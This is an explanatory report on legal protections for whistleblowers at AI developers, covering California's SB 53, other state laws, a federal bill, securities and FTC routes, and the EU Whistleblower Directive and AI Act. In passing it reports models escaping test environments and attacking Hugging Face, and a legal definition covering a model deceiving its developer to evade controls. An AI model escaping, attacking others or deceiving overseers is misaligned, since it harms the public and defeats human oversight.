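American nuclear plants run employee concerns programmes, which let workers report safety problems outside their chain of command, and workers can also contact the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 1996 the commission ordered the operator of the Millstone plant in Connecticut to hire an independent group to oversee its handling of employees' concerns. The plant's reactors were out of service and needed the commission's permission to restart, so the operator had a strong reason to comply. A regulator that could hold back the release of a new AI model would have similar leverage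 over a company that mistreated its whistleblowers.

Ordinary workplace safety provides more evidence that people will report without a reward. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Racial Disparities Affect the Processing of Whistleblower Complaints* (2025) notes that employees trigger more than half of OSHA's inspections. Workers often have a personal stake in these complaints, since a missing guard rail could injure them. An inspector can also see a missing guard rail in minutes, but might need weeks to judge an AI company's tests of whether its model could help someone build biological weapons.

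### When there is no fine to share

Rewards are the hardest of these ideas to transfer to AI. The SEC pays whistleblowers a share of the sanction, but a company that lawfully releases a dangerous model pays no sanction. Even a tester who proved a clear violation might receive nothing under the SEC's rule, because California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would not exceed the SEC's threshold. Without the threshold, a reward of 30 percent of the fine would be $300,000. In the illustration, that would raise her expected benefit to $120,000, which is still less than her expected loss of $150,000.

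Paying whistleblowers a share of the fine could also reward them for waiting, because a violation that spreads to more models may lead to a larger fine. The SEC can reduce an award when a whistleblower reports late, but by then a dangerous model may have been in use for months. A fixed payment for a well-supported warning would remove the incentive to wait and would not depend on a fine, although officials would have to decide which warnings qualified.

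An employee of an AI company might still qualify for an SEC award if the company deceived investors about its safety tests. That would cover a false statement about a test, but not an honest announcement that the company had decided to skip it.

The findings on retaliation apply better to AI companies, because a dismissed employee loses her income whether or not her employer broke the law. Dey and colleagues estimate that a False Claims Act whistleblower can expect a reward of about $140,000, roughly three years' pay for rank-and-file staff. That reward would cover much less of the loss for an AI engineer with valuable shares. Higher unemployment benefits led to more safety complaints, so a fund that replaced part of a dismissed whistleblower's pay and shares might have a similar effect. In the illustration, the fund would have to cover more than 60 percent of the tester's loss before she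 would report.

Compensation would not help if the regulator had no power to act. If a company's release is dangerous but legal, and officials cannot delay it or demand more tests, *p* may be close to zero. The tester would then have little reason to report, even if the reward were large and her job were safe.

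## American law on AI whistleblowers

The United States has no general law that protects everyone who warns the government about a danger. According to Sayidali and colleagues, most state laws cover only reports of illegal acts, and federal laws for private companies cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but only if they work for the government.

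Many of the risks that worry AI researchers involve nothing illegal until they cause harm. Before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, an employee might have noticed that a model could escape from its test environment. Sayidali and her co-authors think it is unclear whether any law would have protected that employee for warning the government.

Lawmakers can close this gap by outlawing more kinds of dangerous conduct, so that ordinary whistleblower laws cover reports of it, or by protecting reports of serious danger whether or not anyone has broken the law. California did both in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026.

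### Who can report under SB 53

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. The list has probably grown since. But companies often keep their training figures secret, so an employee may not know whether the law covers her employer.

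AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework and to publish its reasons within 30 days if it makes an important change. It also bans the developer from misleading the public about catastrophic risks or about whether it follows the framework. Because breaking these rules is illegal, California's older whistleblower law protects any employee who has good reason to think the company has broken one and tells a government agency or someone in the company with the power to investigate. For example, a salesman who learned that managers had skipped a weapons test promised in the framework could report them.

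If the company has broken no law, SB 53 protects only a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include catastrophic harm, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and theft of a model's weights that leads to injury or loss of property. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A covered employee can report a danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager above her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem.

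Nobody knows yet how many people count as covered employees. LawAI suggests that a court could include everyone who works on information security, since they all help prevent the theft of model weights. A stricter court might include only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. A data centre engineer who saw an alarming test result would have to guess whether a court would consider them covered.

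An earlier version of the bill protected contractors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists their removal among the changes lawmakers made to satisfy opponents, along with dropping a requirement for independent audits. Anthropic supported the bill, while two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. LawAI points out that AI companies often use contractors to attack their models to find weaknesses, so some of the people most likely to find a danger have no protection. A contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court that he is legally an employee.

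Outside evaluators lost their protection too. Ganz and Koch note in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that a confidentiality agreement can stop an evaluation organisation from telling a regulator, or even the developer's own board, that the company has ignored its findings. LawAI sees one advantage in protecting a limited group, since people who work on these risks will probably send better-informed reports. That is a poor reason to leave out evaluators, because their job is to test models.

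### More than 50 people or a billion dollars

A covered employee can report a lawful activity only if it creates a "specific and substantial danger" that results from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model

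- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,
- carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

The threshold depends on how bad the incident could be, and the law does not set a minimum probability. Suppose one model has a 0.1 percent chance of causing an accident that kills 10,000 people, and another is almost certain to cause one that kills 40. Only the first could qualify as a catastrophic risk, provided a court considered the 0.1 percent chance material, even though its expected number of deaths is 10 and the second model's is about 40.

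The single-incident rule also excludes some larger harms. If criminals used a model in ten unconnected attacks that each killed 20 people, the 200 deaths would not meet the definition. LawAI adds that a cyberattack directed by a person falls outside the definition, however much damage it does. The definition also leaves out dangerous information that people could easily find elsewhere, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

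Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, calls these conditions unprecedented and argues that they make the law almost unusable. LawAI also worries that employees will stay silent because they cannot calculate the harm from a new kind of risk. A high threshold spares a small government office from complaints about every flaw in a model, but the office could set aside weak reports while the law still protected the people who sent them from dismissal.

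Luskin's verdict seems too harsh for employees who report a broken rule. The threshold does not apply to them, so a tester who reports that managers ignored the framework does not need to estimate how many people might die. Even an employee who reports a catastrophic risk needs only "reasonable cause to believe" the risk exists, a standard that LawAI considers friendly to whistleblowers. The threshold is a much greater obstacle for someone who discovers a serious danger that the company's framework does not mention.

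### The anonymous channel

Large developers must give covered employees a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company. Every month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but it need not share them with an officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

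LawAI sees the quarterly update as a check on the channel itself, because directors can notice if managers keep dismissing complaints. But a report that arrives just after one update could take three months to reach the board, and the company might release the model in the meantime. The employee also has to word her report carefully, because if she calls a release reckless without accusing a particular executive, the chief executive who approved it may receive the report along with the other recipients.

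SB 53 does not explain what makes a channel "reasonable". LawAI notes that the company's own lawyers, or an executive who might be the subject of a complaint, could run it. The law also does not expressly forbid managers from trying to identify the person who reported. If a company lets only covered employees use the channel, managers will have fewer people to suspect.

An employee may use the anonymous reporting channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause for that belief. Suppose an engineer misreads a table of results and honestly concludes that a model can design a new pathogen. She is entitled to report this anonymously. If her manager identifies her and dismisses her, he can argue that a careful engineer would have read the table correctly, and she may have no claim under SB 53.

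The stricter standard discourages people from making groundless accusations to protect themselves from dismissal. It makes more sense for reports to the government than for internal ones, because a colleague could quickly correct a mistake in an internal report and no secret would leave the company.

SB 53 does not expressly protect anyone who goes to the press or the public, even if the danger is imminent. An employee who published her warning after managers and regulators ignored it would therefore take a large legal risk.

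### A small fine for retaliation

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She must first show that her report probably contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons if she had never reported. Shifting the burden of proof this way helps employees because managers hold most of the evidence about their own motives.

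A judge can also order temporary relief before the trial, such as making the company take back a fired employee. The judge must consider whether denying relief would frighten other employees into silence, and the company cannot suspend the order by appealing. If the employee wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

Luskin criticizes SB 53 for not specifying back pay or damages, which are standard in other whistleblower laws, and for letting companies send disputes to private arbitration. An employee can use remedies from other California laws, so she may still recover her lost pay. But she would need a lawyer to tell her how much, and this uncertainty makes it harder to decide whether to report.

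The state's own penalty for retaliation is tiny. According to LawAI, the California Labor Commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000. The cap for breaking other parts of SB 53, such as ignoring the safety framework, is $1 million, which lawmakers had cut from $10 million. For a company that only just counts as large, with $500 million in revenue, the two fines are

$10,000 / $500,000,000 = 0.002 percent and $1,000,000 / $500,000,000 = 0.2 percent.

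For a person who earns $50,000 a year, the same shares would be $1 and $100. The state can fine a company 100 times more for skipping a promised test than for dismissing the employee who reported it. LawAI acknowledges that a lawsuit could cost the company much more than the fine. But the employee would have to be willing to spend years in court against a former employer.

### What California can do with a report

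Employees can call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. According to the committee's analysis, an older law requires officials to keep the caller's identity and information confidential during their initial review. LawAI's objection that the external channels don't require confidentiality is therefore not quite right for the hotline. The same law requires the Attorney General to refer calls to the appropriate government authority. It is less certain whether the caller's name stays confidential after the initial review.

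If a whistleblower's report shows that a large developer has broken SB 53, the Attorney General can sue for a penalty. If it describes a danger that breaks no law, officials have far fewer options, though they may pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. LawAI finds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. A tester who reports that a new model helps novices make a biological weapon could therefore keep her job while the company continues to sell the model.

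The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' incident reports, also lacks clear powers to make them change their behaviour. Any employee can tell the office about a violation, but SB 53 does not name it as a place where covered employees can report a danger that breaks no law. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the office, but most of these involve harm that has already happened, and companies do not have to report every specific danger they discover in a public model. Ganz and Koch therefore argue that the law leaves employees with the burden of warning the state in time.

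Ganz and Koch hope that the office will reduce this burden by telling companies exactly what to assess, but the enacted text gives it only limited means to do so. The office can set up the system through which companies send summaries of risks from internal use, but companies write their own frameworks and can choose any reasonable reporting schedule.

Insiders have little confidence in officials' technical knowledge. Ganz and Koch cite a survey of frontier lab employees by AIWI, a whistleblower charity, in which every respondent was "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. People who distrust the government may have been more likely to respond. The Attorney General's office announced that it was hiring an AI expert, but one person could struggle to handle several complicated reports at once.

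The public cannot yet judge how well these laws work. SB 53 exempts whistleblowers' reports from California's public records law. The Attorney General's yearly summaries of those reports, which will be anonymous and omit trade secrets, begin in January 2027. Until then, there is no official count of the reports California has received. A penalty would be easier to notice, because the Attorney General has to bring a civil lawsuit to collect it.

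### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in 2026, regulates frontier developers much as SB 53 does. But it "lacks whistleblower provisions entirely", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Employees in New York have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law.

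New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's SB 53. It protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if their employer has broken no law. It also covers many contractors, and LawAI notes that significant harm to a single person can be enough. A contractor in Manhattan who found that a model gave lethal medical advice could safely report it, but one in San Francisco could not.

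Under New York's law, an employee who distrusts her managers must still normally make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public authority. There are exceptions, for example if there is an imminent and serious danger or if she reasonably expects her supervisor to destroy evidence. Unlike California, New York does not require AI companies to run an anonymous reporting channel, so an employee who has to tell the company first may have to give her name.

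Illinois enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315, in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A Senate amendment to the bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly, used California's definition of a covered employee. SB 315 requires an anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly summaries. California's SB 53 already requires all three, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents them as improvements on it. The larger difference is that Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, which could find breaches that no employee was willing to report.

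Connecticut's SB 5 has protected whistleblowers at frontier developers since 1 October 2026. It covers people who already count as whistleblowers under state law, as well as employees responsible for handling catastrophic risks who have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Large developers must set up an internal reporting process by 1 January 2027, according to LexBlog. Only the state attorney general can enforce the new rules.

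A state's employment law usually protects people who work in that state. Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that Connecticut's law applies to developers that do business there, which could include companies based in California. It is less certain that an engineer in San Francisco could rely on it. Most American frontier developers are based in or near that city, so California's narrower rules matter more than New York's to most of their staff.

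### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a bill in Congress, would protect AI whistleblowers in every state. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it as S. 1792 in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. It would apply to almost any employer whose staff work on AI, with no minimum revenue or computing power, and would cover contractors and former staff.

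The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* protects reports about three matters:

- a violation of federal law during the development, deployment or use of AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security
- a weakness in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology.

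A person could report any of these to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US Attorney General or a member of Congress. She could also tell a supervisor, or a colleague with the power to deal with the problem. She would need only a reasonable belief that the problem existed, and she would not have to show that 50 people might die.

A whistleblower whose company retaliated against her would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days, she could take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. She would normally have six years from the retaliation to sue. If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs.

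Someone who earned $300,000 a year and spent 18 months out of work would lose $450,000 in pay and be awarded $900,000 before interest. But AI companies pay their staff largely in equity. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that courts have not settled how to treat shares an employee had not yet earned outright when she lost her job. If she also lost $2 million in such shares and the court awarded nothing for them, she would still be $1.55 million worse off. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity explicitly.

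No employment contract could remove these rights, and a company could not force a whistleblower into arbitration before she went to the Department of Labor or a court. A company that dismissed someone for a protected report therefore could not use a confidentiality agreement as a defence. However, Gitau and colleagues point out that the bill does not forbid agreements that discourage reports. An employee who has never heard of the bill may obey a strict agreement she has signed.

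Gitau and colleagues object mainly to a condition in the bill's definition of a violation, that the company failed "to appropriately respond" to a danger. The whistleblower might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. For example, a tester might report that a model can plan attacks on power stations, after managers have responded by adding a filter that testers can easily get past. The company could argue that the filter was an appropriate response and that her report was not protected. Gitau and colleagues would delete the condition, which has no precedent in federal whistleblower law.

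The condition is meant to stop an employee from claiming protection for reporting a well-known danger that the company is already handling competently. But she needs to know before she speaks whether the law will protect her, and she may not know how managers have responded to the danger.

The bill would also leave out violations of state law. This omission is serious because the main rules on safety frameworks currently come from the states, although California's own law would still protect an employee there who reported a breach of SB 53. Staff at outside evaluation organisations would often have no protection against the developer whose model they tested, because the developer does not employ or pay them. The bill sets no fine for retaliation. Gitau and colleagues suggest a fine of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, or $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion.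 They also want to protect people who go public when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious.

S. 1792 was still only a proposal in early December 2026. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which tracks the bill, recorded no activity after the bill's referral to a Senate committee. The proposal's best chance of becoming law is through the yearly defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In June, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the defence bill, Sayidali and colleagues report. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). The two chambers still had to agree on a final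 text.

The table compares the main laws and S. 1792.

| Law | Who can report | Does it protect reports of lawful dangers? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Any employee | No | In force |
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Only catastrophic risks | In force |
| New York's general law | Employees and many contractors | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | In force |
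| Connecticut SB 5 | Employees responsible for catastrophic risks, and others whom state law already protects | Only catastrophic risks | In force |
| Illinois SB 315 | Employees in roles like those in SB 53 | Similar to California | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| S. 1792 | Current and former employees and contractors | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Proposed |

### What a stock market listing adds

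Employees of listed companies have further protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It covers people who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud against shareholders, certain other frauds, or a breach of SEC rules. Google's parent company and Meta have been subject to the Act for years, and SpaceX became subject to it through its listing. Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, but the Act normally applies only once a company's registration with the SEC takes effect.

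A whistleblower can report to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. Luskin lists the remedies as reinstatement with full seniority, back pay with interest and compensation for other losses. These remedies are more certain than those in SB 53, and the employer cannot require arbitration.

The Act's early cases show the risk of loose definitions. According to Gitau and colleagues, more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 ended in dismissal, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress extended the protection to subsidiaries in 2010, which now matters to anyone who works for xAI inside SpaceX. The Supreme Court later held, in *Lawson v. FMR*, that the Act also protects staff of a listed company's contractors. This could help employees of an outside firm that a listed AI company hires to check its safety framework.

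The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 provides double back pay for retaliation and SEC rewards for successful tips. The Supreme Court decided in 2018 that the Act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells only her manager has to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley, and normally has 180 days to complain about retaliation. An SEC rule also forbids anyone to obstruct reports to the agency, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. That rule and the Dodd-Frank protections can apply to private companies too, so they could cover an AI developer that lied to investors before it went public.

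All these laws concern what investors know, so they cover safety only where a company has misled investors about it. If a company promises in its prospectus that it completes every test in its safety framework before a release, a tester who knows that managers skipped one could report a possible fraud. If the company instead discloses that it sometimes releases models before finishing their tests, it has warned investors accurately, and the tester probably has nothing to report to the SEC.

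A company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. In 2021 the federal appeals court that covers California let shareholders proceed with claims that Google's parent had described a security risk as hypothetical after discovering a real problem. An AI company might warn that its models "could" escape from a test when one already has. An employee who knew about the escape could report the statement, even if the escape itself broke no law.

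The false statement also has to matter to a reasonable investor. A $1 million fine for skipping a test would be only 0.01 percent of annual revenue at a company that takes in $10 billion a year, and a court might decide that investors would not care about it. They would care about a test result that could force the company to withdraw its main product. Securities law therefore protects whistleblowers better when the danger they report is to the company's finances than when it is mainly to the public.

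### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate unfair and deceptive business practices whether or not a company sells shares. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month Axios reported that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives.

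These demands give a federal agency a way to obtain internal records that the company would rather not share, which California's emergency office lacks. Whistleblowers could make the demands more precise. An official who asks for "all documents about testing" may receive millions of pages, but an employee could tell the official which model, which week and whose messages to look for.

SB 53 already protects a covered employee who reports a catastrophic risk to the FTC, because the FTC is a federal authority. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees in the state who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal deception, which might include falsely telling customers that safety tests were finished. In most other states, an employee would have to check whether state law protects reports to a federal agency, a question that S. 1792 would settle.

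The FTC's powers were not designed for AI catastrophes. A company that openly admits its model is dangerous has not deceived anyone by selling it. The agency could argue that the release was unfair, but it would generally have to show that the model was likely to cause consumers substantial harm that they could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh. This would be hard to prove before any harm occurred.

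### Trade secrets

AI companies object that disclosure rules can give away valuable secrets. xAI made this argument when it sued to stop AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. A federal court refused to suspend the law, and xAI appealed, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

The objection is stronger against rules that require publication, since competitors can read what a company must publish, while a whistleblower's report goes to an official. SB 53 tells the Attorney General to strongly consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before sharing a report. Companies can redact secrets from the documents they publish, but they must explain why where possible and keep the full version for five years. Officials could still leak a report or lose it to hackers, and the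 report might contain details of how to misuse a model.

Employees also risk being sued for taking a company's trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to someone who confidentially discloses a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover an employee who reports a danger that she does not suspect is illegal. A covered employee in California who was sued over her report could argue that the lawsuit was itself illegal retaliation, but she would have to make that argument as a defendant.

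A whistleblower can lower the risk by taking as little information as possible. If a model gave usable weapons instructions in 40 of 50 trials, an official can act on a note of that result, the test date and the file name, without the model's weights or the company's training methods.

### Where federal preemption stands

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that led the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court (Baker Botts, *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force*, 2026).

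An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's AI law. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), Colorado's was the only state law that Trump's order had specifically criticised. A victory in that case would not automatically affect SB 53, which has different requirements from Colorado's law and applies to different companies.

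The more direct threat to SB 53 comes from Congress. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would stop states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. In *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the Future of Privacy Forum expects the draft to have the greatest effect on the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

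The draft has its own ban on retaliation, but the Future of Privacy Forum describes the ban as protecting employees who report violations of federal AI laws. Unlike California's SB 53, the draft would not require companies to tell staff about their rights or provide an anonymous channel. It is stricter in other respects. A company could be fined up to $1 million for each day that it violated the law, for example by ignoring its own framework. Independent organisations would also check large developers every six months.

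In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four other House members. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. SB 53 remains in force for now, but it does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The contract exception could matter to employees on military or intelligence projects, where a contract may impose strict secrecy.

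If Congress passed the June draft unchanged, general whistleblower laws would remain in force, because the draft exempts laws that apply to every industry. A contractor in New York would still be protected for reporting a substantial danger that broke no law, as would an employee in California for reporting a violation of the new federal rules. But if a court decided that SB 53's whistleblower chapter was part of California's regulation of AI development, a safety tester in San Francisco could no longer count on its protection for reporting a catastrophic risk that broke no law.

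## European law on AI whistleblowers, and one report tested under each law

A contractor who tests AI models in Dublin has stronger legal protection than one who does the same work in San Francisco. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learned about through their work. Since August 2026 it has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act.

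The Directive sets a minimum standard, which each member state had to write into its own law by December 2021. All of them had formally done so by July 2025, according to Koivula and Koch's guide to the AI Act for whistleblowers. However, the European Commission found in 2024 that several countries' laws still fell short of the standard, including on retaliation. A whistleblower therefore needs to check the national law that applies to her job.

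### Who can report, and what

The Directive covers employees, self-employed people, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and anyone who works under a contractor, subcontractor or supplier. It also covers former staff, and job applicants who discover a breach during recruitment. Protection extends to people who help a whistleblower in confidence, colleagues and relatives whom the company might punish, and any business the whistleblower owns or works for.

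The Directive protects some people whom California's SB 53 does not. Suppose a developer hires an outside firm to test a model, and one of the firm's employees reports the developer to the authorities. SB 53 does not protect her, because she doesn't work for the developer. The Directive bars the developer from retaliating against her or punishing her firm by cancelling the contract.

A whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach that the Directive covers. She can report a reasonable suspicion, a breach that is very likely to happen or an attempt to hide one. She can also report conduct that obeys the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. For example, a developer might split a large change to a model into many small updates so that none seems to need a new risk assessment.

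The Directive's main limit is that it covers only breaches of the letter or purpose of EU law, so even a serious danger falls outside it if it breaches neither. The Directive also leaves in place national rules on classified information and on the confidentiality of legal advice.

### Channels and deadlines

Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel. An impartial person or department must follow up on each report, and the company must acknowledge the report within seven days. Within three months of the acknowledgement, the company must tell the whistleblower what it has done or plans to do, and why. It must open the channel to its own workers, but can decide whether to open it to contractors.

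Each EU country decides whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports, whereas California requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel. The Directive still protects someone who reports anonymously if the company later identifies her.

She can also skip the internal channel and go straight to a national authority. Governments must encourage people to report internally first, but only where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the person sees no risk of retaliation. The authority must normally acknowledge the report within seven days, unless she asks it not to, and must give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. It must also tell her the final outcome of any investigation.

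These deadlines require a company to respond, but they don't ensure that it fixes the problem. A company could reply after three months that it had looked into a skipped safety test and considered the test unnecessary. The whistleblower would then know that she had to take her report outside the company.

Finding the right national authority may be difficult. Several American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, but when Koivula and Koch wrote their guide in 2025, Ireland had not designated a specialised body to receive reports about AI. A general commissioner accepted them instead.

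### Going to the press or the public

The Directive protects someone who goes public in two situations. In the first, she has already reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally, and nobody took appropriate action before the deadline. An internal report alone is not enough. In the second, she has reasonable grounds to believe one of the following:

- The breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public, for instance because the damage would be irreversible.
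- Reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve little, perhaps because someone might destroy the evidence or the authority is colluding with the company.

If she reports internally, waits for the answer and then goes to an authority, more than six months may pass before she can safely speak in public, or more than nine if the authority needs the longer period. Frontier models are released so often that the model she is worried about might already have a successor by then. The exception for imminent or obvious danger therefore matters more in AI than in a slower industry, but she has to judge for herself whether a court would agree that it applies.

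Koivula and Koch caution that European countries have written this part of the Directive into law in different ways, often with restrictions that make it a last resort.

### Who has to prove retaliation

Suppose a safety engineer in Paris reports a skipped test in March and loses her bonus in May. Under the Directive, she has to prove that she made the report and lost the bonus. The court then presumes the company retaliated, and the company must prove that it had "duly justified grounds" for its decision. In California, she would first have to show that her report probably contributed to the loss.

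The Directive forbids some forms of retaliation that would be hard to spot from outside, such as withholding training, giving a bad reference or referring someone to a psychiatrist. It also forbids blacklisting across an industry, which is a real worry when only a handful of companies train frontier models.

A whistleblower does not break a confidentiality agreement if she reasonably believed she had to disclose the information to reveal a breach. The same condition protects her if the company sues her over trade secrets. She can still face prosecution if she committed a separate crime to get the information, for example by hacking into a colleague's account. No employment contract can remove her rights or force her into arbitration.

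The Directive requires countries to provide full compensation for retaliation and to penalise companies that retaliate, but it leaves the details of both to national law. An engineer who lost shares as well as pay would have to find out how her country's courts value the shares. Countries must also penalise people who knowingly make false reports.

### How Article 87 brings in the AI Act

Under Article 87 of the AI Act, the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation", according to the text reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* page. The article took effect on 2 August 2026, the general starting date of the AI Act.

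In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, such as some used in recruitment, to December 2027 or August 2028. It did not change Article 87 or the general date of application. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, which incorporates the changes, still gives that date as 2 August 2026.

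Some reports about AI may have qualified earlier, because the Directive already covered product safety, consumer protection, privacy and network security. AIWI argues that the Directive covered the AI Act from the beginning because the Act is itself a product safety law. Since August, people reporting a breach of the Act have not needed that argument.

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market, according to the text in a database run by ETO, an American technology policy group. A developer might therefore argue that the Act did not cover a test it skipped before release. The argument is weaker once the company sells the model in Europe, because providers of the most advanced models must then evaluate them and reduce severe risks. It is stronger for a model that only the company's own staff use, and Koivula and Koch think it unclear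 whether the Directive covers risks from such models.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

The European AI Office opened its own whistleblower channel on 24 November 2025. It is for people with a professional connection to a company that provides general-purpose models, or to certain AI systems that the office supervises. They can use the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* to report in any official EU language and attach documents.

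A person who reports through the tool can remain anonymous and still read updates and answer officials' questions through a secure inbox. According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the office should confirm receipt within seven working days and say within 14 whether it can handle the case. It should give feedback on any action within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

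Three staff members receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with anyone else, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). AIWI thinks these promises go further than those of any other EU-level channel, but it advised the AI Office on the channel's policies, so it isn't a neutral judge. It also acknowledges that it cannot verify how well the protections work in practice.

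As with a company hotline, the questions that officials ask the company could still give away someone from a small team.

A whistleblower also has to choose the right form. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* compares the tool with the office's two other complaint routes, one for the general public and one for businesses that build products on another company's model. Those two routes require a name and contact details.

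The Commission does not appear to have published any figures on the tool's use. The Directive requires governments to send the Commission yearly statistics on reports to national authorities, if they have them, but this duty does not apply to the AI Office.

### What the office can do with a report

For the channel's first eight months, the office receiving its reports could not yet enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to correct a problem and impose fines, as 高 (2026) reports in the Yicai article *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. It can also require a company to withdraw a model from the market.

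The maximum fine for a model provider is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

The office has started to use these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

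The July changes also gave the office power to inspect certain AI systems, including many that run on a model from the same company. Inspectors can enter business premises, copy records and question staff, but only at premises in the EU. They could visit a developer's office in Dublin, but not the San Francisco laboratory where it trained the model.

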